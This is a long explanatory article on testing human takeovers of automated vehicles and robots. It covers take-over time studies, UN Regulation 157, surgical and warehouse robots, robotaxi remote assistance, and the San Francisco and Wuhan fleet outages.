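Drivers can easily miss the signal that confirms a handoff. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a reviewer describes a hands-free motorway feature with a green steering wheel icon, on which the hands turn gray when the driver may let go. In bright sunlight he struggled to see the change on the windscreen display, and the steering wheel hid the other copy of the icon. His mistake was harmless, but a driver who mistakes green hands for gray lets go of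 the wheel when the car isn't steering itself. Tests of the signal should therefore include low sun, drivers of different heights and a dead screen, which the simulator study *Under pressure* examined along with a ransomware attack.

### How long drivers take

Most of the evidence on handoffs comes from driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from the request to take over, or from a critical event on the road if there was no request, until the driver intervened. The studies supplied 520 average times, each for one group of people in one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

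Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver is holding a device | +1.33 s |
| The driver has more time available | +1.35 s |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| It is the driver's second takeover, not the first | −1.00 s |
| There is a request to take over, not just an event on the road | −0.58 s |
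| The request includes a sound, not just a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect, possibly because older drivers compensate by acting sooner than they need to.

Testing one person ten times is cheaper than testing ten people once, and most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. But practice shortens takeover time by a second, and a driver on a real motorway may not have had a takeover request for months. Testers should therefore report each person's first takeover separately.

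Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, because they use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. A slow average is therefore not necessarily a bad result, and Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a fast average as a design target.

The 2.72-second figure can't be used as the time a driver needs, because the averages leave out people who never responded, and crashes come from those people and the very slow ones. The published standard deviation of 1.45 seconds doesn't measure how much drivers vary, only the spread between group averages. Only five of the studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish a safe time budget from their analysis. According to one earlier review they discuss, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate.

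A test also needs realistic distractions. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts distractions by whether they occupy the driver's eyes, ears, hands or mind. A tester could include at least one of each kind, plus a handheld phone.

### First touch and competent control

Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined stopped timing the response when the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A startled driver can do either before looking at the road. In several studies, drivers who were short of time or under a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

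A driver's first input when taking over isn't always the brake or the wheel. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study, more than half of the drivers' responses in non-critical situations were presses on the accelerator, while more than 55% in critical situations were presses on the brake. A test that logs only steering and braking would therefore record many drivers in non-critical situations as late.

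Competent control needs its own definition. A tester might require the car to stay within 30 centimetres of its normal lane position for five seconds, with steering no more erratic than the same person's ordinary driving. Suppose one driver touches the wheel after 1.6 seconds, swerves, and meets that standard after 12 seconds. Another waits 3.1 seconds and meets it after six. The first has the shorter takeover time, but I would consider the second much safer. The results should also include the closest approach to another vehicle and the hardest braking, because a driver can nearly hit someone before settling into the lane.

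### When the car gives no warning

A car can issue a takeover request only if it detects a problem. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Twenty staff and students from the University of Leeds watched an automated car follow a bend in a simulator at about 18 miles per hour. Partway through each run, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift. With no alert, the participants had to notice the drift themselves, pull a paddle behind the wheel to take control, and keep the car on the road.

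The failure had 28 versions, four of which were repeated. In the most severe of those four, the car would have reached the edge of the road in 2.23 seconds if nobody acted. In half of their runs, participants also had to count target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

Mole and colleagues measured the safety margin, meaning the time the car still had before reaching the edge when the driver took over. Without the letter task, the average fitted this line, in seconds:

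margin at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time from failure to road edge

Reaction time is whatever is left after subtracting the margin, which gives these values for three of the repeated failures:

| Time from failure to road edge | Average reaction time | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

People took longest to react to the slowest drift, but they also had the largest margin on it, and the margin is what keeps the car on the road. Even the margin doesn't account for everything that happens after the first touch. Drivers left the road nine times, all after taking control, and in at least one case the driver had taken control with 0.9 seconds left.

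The letter task reduced drivers' margin by about 0.1 seconds. It also made their first steering correction about 12% smaller than it would have been with the same margin left but no task. The effect is small, but both changes leave the car closer to the edge.

Variation within each person accounted for about 61% of the spread in the predicted margins, and differences between people for about 35%. Picking quick drivers therefore removes less of the risk than one might expect, because even quick drivers have slow moments. Measuring those moments takes repeated trials, but people get faster with repetition. I would test a large group once each to see how people respond when surprised, and a small group many times to see how much each person varies.

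Mole and colleagues used these results to predict how drivers outside the experiment would cope with a failure that leaves two seconds, roughly what a car has if it goes straight on at a bend. They predicted that 1.3% would fail to keep the car on the road, or 4.4% with the letter task. They regard these figures as a best case because every run contained a failure, there was no other traffic, and people had little to look at except the road. If surprise added one second, more than 75% of failures on their two example bends, one rural and one on a motorway, would take the car out of its lane. That second comes from studies of announced takeovers, so the 75% is an extrapolation, and nobody in the experiment was over 32. Even so, the estimate is a good reason not to accept a test in which the driver knows a failure is coming.

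### UN Regulation 157 and the ten seconds

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver watching. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, says that the first version allowed up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and that the 01 series of amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

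The handoff begins with a *transition demand*, the car's request that the driver take over. The car must issue one as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, or a failure that stops it meeting the regulation. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must escalate within four seconds. The car then begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, stopping with its hazard lights on. It may start this manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.

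So ten seconds is the minimum time the car must wait, and doesn't measure how quickly a driver can take over. But after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres per second. If it holds that speed until the manoeuvre starts and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal upper limit, the distances are:

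| Moment | Time after the request | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| Latest point for a stronger warning | 4 s | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the manoeuvre | 10 s | 361 m |
| Standstill | 19 s | 524 m |

For a planned event, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, the car has to request the handoff early enough that it can still stop before the exit. On these figures, that is at least 524 metres before the exit, and more if the car brakes gently. If the car first detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead, however, it would reach the lorry in 5.5 seconds, which is too soon for a ten-second handoff, so it has to brake by itself. The ten seconds are useful only if the car can still drive safely while it waits, so a tester should put an obstacle in the lane during the request.

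The car also has to check that there is a driver to hand over to. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after showing both signs. While complying with each of those limits, the car could take 30 seconds to detect the problem, warn for 15, wait ten after the demand and brake for nine. It would stop 64 seconds after the driver fell asleep, more than two kilometres down the road.

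The regulation addresses the first-touch problem in one of its rules. After a request, taking hold of the wheel ends automated driving only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough while holding the wheel also ends it. Looking at the road is better evidence than holding the wheel, though a person can look straight at a hazard and not understand it. Testers should include cases such as a driver who grips the wheel while reading a phone, or a passenger who reaches across to hold it.

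The Council of the EU said the UN vehicle forum could amend Regulation 157 in June 2026, so testers should check these times against the text in force.

### Workers beside robots

A factory robot that jams can usually stand still while it waits, so nobody needs to react within three seconds. The danger comes at the confirmation step, when a worker goes in to clear the jam believing the robot is under manual control, but the computer that runs the production line can still start it.

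During manual work inside the cell, the worker normally holds a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in fright. To test the handoff, a colleague outside the cell sends a start command from the line computer while the worker holds the switch in the middle. The robot should ignore the command. The tester then has the worker leave the cell and hand the robot back, and checks that it stays still until someone outside confirms that the cell is empty. The tester also checks whether workers understand the robot's error messages by showing them a real one and asking what they would touch first. If half of them choose the wrong part, the message has failed, even if everyone got to the cell within a minute.

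### Surgeons and their teams

A surgical robot often can't hand its task directly to the surgeon, who operates the instruments from a console a few metres from the patient. When the robot fails, an assistant at the table may have to free the instruments and move the arms away before the surgeon, now in sterile gloves, can continue by hand.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2016) covers 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. The team switched to a technique without the robot in 7.3% of the reports, restarted the system in 3.1% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. These are percentages of reports, most of which concerned a malfunction, so they don't show how likely an operation is to need a switch. The machines in the reports are also now more than a decade old. I would use the reports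 to choose test cases rather than to estimate rates.

A team can rehearse this kind of switch on a model of a patient. The tester freezes one arm with its grasper closed on artificial tissue and starts a simulated bleed. Before anyone touches the robot, the tester should ask the team which instrument is holding something. The tester should record when the team notices, when it releases the grasper, when the arms are clear and when the surgeon controls the bleeding. The last of these times corresponds to competent control. The tester should also measure the pull on the tissue, because dragging a closed grasper out of a patient may clear the arms quickly but can injure the patient.

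### Robots that ask before they act

In some handoffs, the person makes a decision rather than taking the controls. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a rule for when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person what to do. The model generates several actions and a confidence for each, and the rule keeps the actions whose confidence is above a cut-off. If exactly one is left, the robot does it. Otherwise, it asks.

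The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, which many runtime monitors use to set their alarm thresholds. The tester ranks the model's confidence in the correct action across 99 instructions, from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th value as the cut-off. This keeps the correct action among the options at least 90% of the time.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and someone tells the warehouse robot to take a pallet "to the bay by the door", but there are two such bays. If the model gives them confidences of 0.48 and 0.41, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the person means. If it gives them 0.86 and 0.08, only the first is above the cut-off, so the robot goes there without asking.

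Changed conditions, such as new phrasing, can break this guarantee, as they can with an alarm threshold. Even when it holds, the correct action may be missing from the options up to 10% of the time. If the correct bay falls below the cut-off and one wrong bay stays above it, the robot goes to the wrong place without asking a question or raising an alarm. A tester should count these silent failures separately from needless questions. The rule also covers only the choice of action, so a robot can choose the right bay and still drop the pallet on the way.

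Later work has tried to reduce how often robots ask questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the language model worked examples of reasoning about similar instructions before it rates its options, then applies the same kind of statistical cut-off. Recova, the two-armed system, asks for help after something has gone wrong and its own repair has failed. Asking before acting helps with an ambiguous instruction but not with a slipping grip, and by the time Recova asks, it may already have dropped the glass.

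The test should continue until the person has answered and the robot has acted on the answer. A worker who gets 40 questions a day may start choosing the first option without reading it. Testers can check for this by putting the correct option last in some trials and seeing whether the share of right answers drops.

### Can a person be the fallback?

Regulation 157 assumes that a person who isn't watching can still take over, given enough warning. The simulator averages support this for most drivers. Even with time added for a handheld phone, the typical takeover time is well below ten seconds, and a warning with sound shortens it further.

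The opposing view is that people are poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works, so the machine should be able to reach a safe state without them. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the safety operator had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Both sides can cite this case. The operator wasn't watching the road as her job required, but an alert when the car first detected Herzberg would have given the operator about twice the average takeover time.

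I think much of the disagreement disappears once we separate faults the car detects from faults it doesn't. If the car detects a fault and can keep driving for ten seconds, the consequence of an inattentive driver is a stop on the motorway. Driving on after a failure requires backup parts, and WHO 13's *Mercedes’ Drive Pilot could safely free up time for freeway commuters*, from 2022, describes a car with duplicate steering and braking components so that it could still give a ten-second handoff. If the car doesn't detect the fault, the driver gets no request to take over and no ten-second warning. Mole and colleagues' results apply to this second case, and they are much less reassuring, even though the people they tested were watching the road and expected trouble.

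This makes the direction of the car market a little worrying. Engineers call a system *Level 3* if drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over, and *Level 2* if they must watch all the time. BMW and Mercedes-Benz are dropping their current Level 3 systems in favour of more capable Level 2 ones because of cost, weak demand and slow regulation, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes plans to skip Level 3 altogether, but Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* says that the company is still working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h. Since the reasons are mainly commercial, the retreat isn't evidence that drivers failed to take over. But it gives more drivers the harder job of catching failures without a warning from the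 car. Engadget's reviewer had to grab the wheel when his car began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching vehicle.

The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against underestimating the demands on people who supervise automated driving systems. A tester can find out how much a design depends on the supervisor by repeating every handoff trial with a person in the seat who does nothing.

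## Testing remote help, for one robot and for a whole fleet

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so anyone who helps it while it drives must work from a control centre, possibly on another continent. Many warehouse robots also rely on remote help, with one supervisor in an office overseeing perhaps thirty machines. This is affordable because the machines rarely need help at the same moment. A tester has to examine both how a single request is answered and what happens when most of the fleet sends requests in the same half hour.

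### From the request to the answer

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, replied on 17 February, as did the robotaxi company Waymo. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox followed on 3 March and Tesla on 26 March. Put together, the letters describe roughly this path:

1. The vehicle meets something its software can't resolve, such as an unusual road closure. A Motional car stops and sends its surroundings and a proposed plan.
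2. Software passes the request to a free person. Waymo keeps its agents in a common pool and matches each request with one certified for that type of problem.
3. The person answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The vehicle's own software checks the advice against its sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. If remote advice doesn't solve the problem, the company sends somebody to the vehicle.

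Waymo says in its letter that its agents don't watch any particular car and that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers. Because no agent is watching, this kind of remote assistance can't catch a silent failure, in which the car sends no request. Requests that the cars resolve themselves could also make the average response look fast, so a tester should report them separately, along with the slowest 1% of response times for the rest.

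The check in step 4 is the main protection against bad advice, but it works only if the car can perceive what the person got wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although its software could have rejected that information.

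### Delay and staffing

The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Markey's staff. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds.

| Company | One-way network delay | What the vehicle does without remote help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | 100–140, 500 at worst | Not given (treated as confidential) |
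| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | 200 | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Drives on to a suitable place and pulls over |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | Can pull over by itself |

Markey's office treats the spread in these delays as a safety concern, which seems overstated for remote assistance to a stopped car. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters if the person takes 20 seconds to study the scene. The time that matters runs from the car's request to its next movement, including any wait for someone to become available. Waymo puts the average time until advice arrives at "a matter of seconds", but an average from ordinary days is a poor guide to delays on a bad day.

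Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often cars need help and for how long, and all seven companies declined to disclose how often their cars need it.

Shift lengths also vary: Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. A tester who measures response times only at the start of a shift will miss any effect of fatigue, so some trials should fall in the last hour of the longest shift.

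### When the remote person drives

Remote driving depends much more on the network, because the person sees the road late and the vehicle receives each command late. With Motional's two delays, a car at 10 miles per hour would roll 1.7 metres between an obstacle appearing and a brake command arriving, not counting the person's reaction time. (Motional doesn't allow remote driving, so this is only an illustration.) According to research that Markey's office cites, even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

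Among the seven companies, only Tesla says that its staff may take direct control. Tesla describes this in its letter as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Before the operator takes over, the company also checks the connection quality and the health of the car's systems.

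Two Tesla robotaxis have crashed while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026). The article draws on TechCrunch's reading of federal crash reports that Tesla had earlier redacted. Both crashes happened in Austin, Texas, with a safety monitor on board and no passengers. In July 2025, an operator took over after the monitor asked for help, then sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour.

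Tesla hasn't said how many times its operators have driven remotely, so two crashes aren't enough to judge how risky it is. The second crash happened below the company's 10 mph limit, so the limit reduced the force of the collision but didn't prevent it. Tesla doesn't list automatic braking for obstacles among the protections in its letter. A tester should check whether it stays on during remote driving by having an operator steer towards a foam barricade on a closed track. The tester can then repeat the run with half a second of added delay, with a frozen picture, and with the link cut halfway through.

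Remote workers' job titles are a poor guide to which tests a company needs. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a remote agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. A system like that needs some of the remote-driving tests because a person chooses when the car moves and roughly where.

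### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Just over 800 of them entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco.

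Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it has interpreted the junction correctly. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. As the outage continued into the evening, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

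The California State Assembly reports that Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two for each car in the area. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), wrongly report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Most of these stops wouldn't count as immobilisations, because a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then moves off on remote advice doesn't need retrieving. A tester should therefore record every long stop in a live lane, however it ends.

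City dispatchers trying to clear the streets had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached Waymo's executives quickly when he contacted them himself. The city's transportation authority reported that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation (SFCTA, 2026).

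Accounts differ on who moved the cars. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside crews or tow trucks, and two cases in which emergency crews moved a car. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, testified that its responders had to move many of the cars. A log of who moved each car, and when, would settle the question.

Waymo also let the problem continue longer than necessary. Its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it didn't cancel trips in progress or pause the service immediately, and the power company's estimates of when the lights would return were too optimistic. In the evening it suspended the service, directed cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

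Waymo attributes the problem to the backlog, which fits its account of how the cars behaved through the day. Shortly after the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith listed other possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost contact with the remote staff, which is plausible because the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. They might have rejected the advice they received. Or the company might have handled its queue badly, causing longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. Several of these could have happened together. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

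Waymo has since updated its software to alert the whole fleet to power cuts, so that cars cross dark junctions with fewer requests for remote help. It has also revised its response to outages, trained its hotline staff further, and introduced a system that ranks problems by urgency. The company says it can bring in more people during a major incident, but at the hearing it couldn't say how many. The software change is probably the most important, because it reduces requests from every car at once.

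### How a queue gets out of hand

An invented example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 40 remote staff, and each request takes a person 45 seconds. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour. The number of busy staff is

cars × requests per car per hour × 45 ÷ 3,600 = 800 × 1 × 45 ÷ 3,600 = 10

Three quarters of the staff are free, and almost every car gets an immediate answer.

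Then a blackout raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, or 8,000 in all. Answering them would take 100 people. The 40 on duty can answer 3,200 an hour, so the backlog at first grows by 4,800 an hour, or 80 a minute.

It can't grow at that rate for long if each car waits where it is, because a waiting car sends no new requests. A car that sends ten requests per hour of driving drives for six minutes between them. After about 20 minutes, the fleet settles into a pattern in which new requests arrive as fast as the staff can answer them:

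| Staff on duty | Cars standing still at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 89 | about 45 seconds |
| 40 | 480 | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 640 | 24 minutes |

With 40 staff, more than half the fleet is blocking a road, yet all of them are working at full speed and the dashboard shows a steady 3,200 answers an hour. A company that tracks only staff output would not see the situation getting worse. The number of waiting cars and the age of the oldest request are much better warnings.

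The order of the queue matters too. A car that stops in front of a fire engine waits more than eight minutes if it joins the back of the queue, but only about a second if it goes to the front, because with 40 people taking 45 seconds each, somebody becomes free about once a second. Good triage therefore helps the most urgent cars even when the company is badly short of staff, provided the software can identify those cars, for example from a siren or a firefighter's call.

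The example assumes that every car can drive off as soon as it has its answer, which isn't always true on a real street. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in San Francisco. In such a jam, staff may have to free one car before advice to the next one helps, and a system that treats each request separately can waste answers on cars that can't move.

### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 cars stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with vehicles passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

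The help buttons appear to have worked in the narrow sense of reaching somebody. AP (2026) describes a passenger who was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. A test that ends when the operator answers would not have detected this failure.

Other passengers couldn't safely get out. Insurance Journal reports that one man reached customer service only after more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes, and that staff told him to stay in the car. He later called the police, who arranged for somebody to drive it to safety after he had been inside for nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives a second account of a two-hour trip, in which the car left the carriageway after its SOS system responded.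 The app had kept showing the trip as active, so anyone relying on it would have thought the car was still moving.

The police's preliminary finding was a "system malfunction", which doesn't identify a cause. About half an hour into the second passenger's wait, an automated message in the car attributed the problem to a network issue. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system, rather than a failure of the driving software. His explanation is an informed guess that agrees with the message, but neither is the result of an investigation.

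If Zhu is right, the two outages call for different tests. According to Waymo, most of the cars that stalled in San Francisco had a working link, but nobody was free to answer. Wuhan's cars would have lost the link, and more staff at the control centre could have done little about it. The letters to Markey deal mostly with lost links. Waymo says its cars can drive on and pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, but in the blackout some waited at junctions for a late answer. A car needs a time limit for both a lost link and a late answer, and a tester should try them separately.

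### Six trials

Most of these trials can start with simulated vehicles and real staff. The parts that involve moving cars should be run on a closed track, or on quiet streets with a safety driver in each car.

| Trial | What the tester does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | Blocks the link to one car, then to every car in a district | Where each car stops and how long it stays in a live lane |
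| Flood the queue | Has simulated cars send ten times the usual number of requests | The slowest answers, the number of waiting cars, and when the company pauses its service |
| Remove half the staff | Logs out one control centre in a busy hour, without warning | The time until others take over, and any type of request nobody can answer |
| Call as a firefighter | Rings the emergency line from the street and asks for a car to move | The time until somebody answers, and until the car has moved |
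| Give bad advice | Tells a car on a closed track that a blocked path is clear | Whether the car refuses |
| Close an area | Sends an official order to leave several streets | The time until the last car is out |

The network trial should include the moment the link returns. If all 800 cars in the invented example reconnect together and each sends a request, 40 people need 15 minutes to answer them. A company can spread out the requests by having safely parked cars wait longer before they reconnect. The tester should also combine trials, because several things can fail at once in a real disaster. San Francisco lost traffic lights and mobile networks on the same evening, and an earthquake could disable a control centre as well.

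When a fleet loses remote staff, which staff it loses can matter as much as how many. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and half in the United States, and work moves automatically to another site if one fails. But the team that handles collisions and deals with the police is entirely in the United States. If the American centres went offline, the remaining agents might answer every question about dark traffic signals but include nobody certified to help after a crash.

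Some companies plan to reduce demand when they run short of staff. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its staff are in real time and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. The flood trial should show whether that happens early enough. In the invented example, the queue peaks after about 20 minutes, so a manager who needs half an hour to approve a pause will act too late.

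The firefighter should call under realistic conditions, from a noisy street at 3 am, without knowing the company's terms and with only the number on the side of the car. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes answered but couldn't move the car, and firefighters then had to do it. The trial should therefore continue until the lane is clear, with a firefighter who has never moved that model carrying out any manual steps.

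A warehouse can run a smaller version in an afternoon. Moving a rack into a main aisle may cause all thirty robots to request help from the same supervisor within a few minutes. The tester can see how many robots stop in front of a fire exit, whether the supervisor can answer all the requests with one reply, and what happens if the supervisor is away.

### California's rules

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, which take effect in stages. Remote drivers and remote assistants must have a driving licence and training, and must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services. The California State Assembly notes that a foreign licence is valid, so companies may keep remote staff abroad. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but the rules set no such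 limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles.

Since 1 July 2026, each company has had to run a dedicated phone line for emergency services whenever its vehicles are on public roads. Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds, both on that line and on a voice link that responders can use beside the vehicle. The longest hold during the blackout was 53 minutes.

Local emergency officials can also order driverless vehicles out of an area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, and no more of its vehicles may enter.

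Both limits are easy to measure, but a company can meet them without clearing the road. It can answer in 20 seconds and take half an hour to move the car, or send the order to leave within a minute to cars that are stuck behind one another. The 30-second limit also covers only answers to the emergency services. The Assembly and DMV summaries give no limit for answering a car that is waiting at a dark signal, which is where the trouble in San Francisco began. A tester should report the time until the road was clear alongside the legal times.

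The rules may expand. The CPUC (2026), the state commission that authorises paid rides, published a proposed decision on driverless passenger service on 4 September. It has no legal effect unless the commissioners approve it, and the earliest they can consider it is 8 October.

### Backup staff or a car that needs fewer answers

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued after the blackout that the federal government should regulate remote operations. According to Cyprus Mail, she thinks people are there for the moments when the system doesn't respond as it should, so regulators must make sure a backup exists for a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Markey's office has called for a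 federal investigation and is working on legislation.

Waymo, by contrast, sees a slow answer from remote staff as a cause of delay, not danger. It says the car does all the driving, can reject advice, and avoids collisions without anyone's help. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that the location of the remote staff had made no difference in the outage.

Waymo's description fits collisions reasonably well, since none of the accounts of the blackout describes a crash caused by a late answer. It fits obstruction much less well, because an ambulance that waits 40 minutes behind a stalled car is a safety problem even if the car hits nothing. Smith makes a similar distinction using the industry's automation levels. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help counts as Level 4, which needs no human fallback. He argues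 that Level 3 may be the better label for a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

Backup staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they can't help a car that has lost its link, and they are expensive to keep for rare events. In the invented example, a company would need 60 more people than it normally has on duty, and only ten of the 100 would be busy on an ordinary day. Better software reduces the requests its designers expected, but the next emergency may produce different ones. Some people also have to be near the cars, because about 60 of Waymo's needed somebody to fetch them.

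A rule could leave the balance to the company and test the outcome. The regulator would limit how long a car may stand in a live lane and how many may do so at once. The company would have to meet both limits in two trials, one with the queue flooded with requests and one with the network down. With 40 staff, the company in the example could pass the first trial only if its software cut the surge from ten requests per car per hour to fewer than four, or if its cars cleared the lane before they waited. Hiring 60 people would also let it pass that trial, but would not help it pass the one with the network down.

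## Keeping records that show what failed and why

It is still unclear what caused the Wuhan outage or who moved the stalled cars in San Francisco. Records could settle both questions, but only if the machines and control centres stored the right data at the time. Testers can check whether such systems store that data before an accident happens.

### What each entry is for

An automated machine may crash with nobody watching. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which defines a minimum set of data for cars to record, notes that the driving system could hold the only first-hand record of a crash. The table lists what any robot's record needs and, for each item, the question an investigator can't answer without it.

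| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Did the stop command come before or after the brakes began to act? |
| Sensor data, or a summary of them | Could the scanner detect the obstacle at all? |
| Software version, model version and settings | Did an update change the robot's behaviour, and do other robots have the same fault? |
| Proposed action | Did the model choose the wrong movement, or did something alter it afterwards? |
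| Executed action, as measured | Did the motors and brakes follow the command? |
| Alarms | Did a monitor detect the failure, and did anybody receive the alert? |
| Mode changes | Was the robot in a degraded mode, with a lower speed limit, at the time? |
| Human commands | Did a person order the movement? |
| Who was in control | Whose job was it to stop the robot at that moment? |

The last two entries can differ in remote assistance, where a person gives advice but the car stays in control. The record should include the advice, the car's response and, ideally, the picture on the assistant's screen, which may have been half a second old.

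The proposed and executed actions can also differ for good reasons, such as when a safety check slows the robot down. The record that Or suggests keeps everything about such a decision together: the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the limits in force, the evidence, the decision itself (authorise, modify, block, fall back or escalate to a person) and any fallback. An investigator can then see what the model proposed and what information the safety layer had when it allowed the action.

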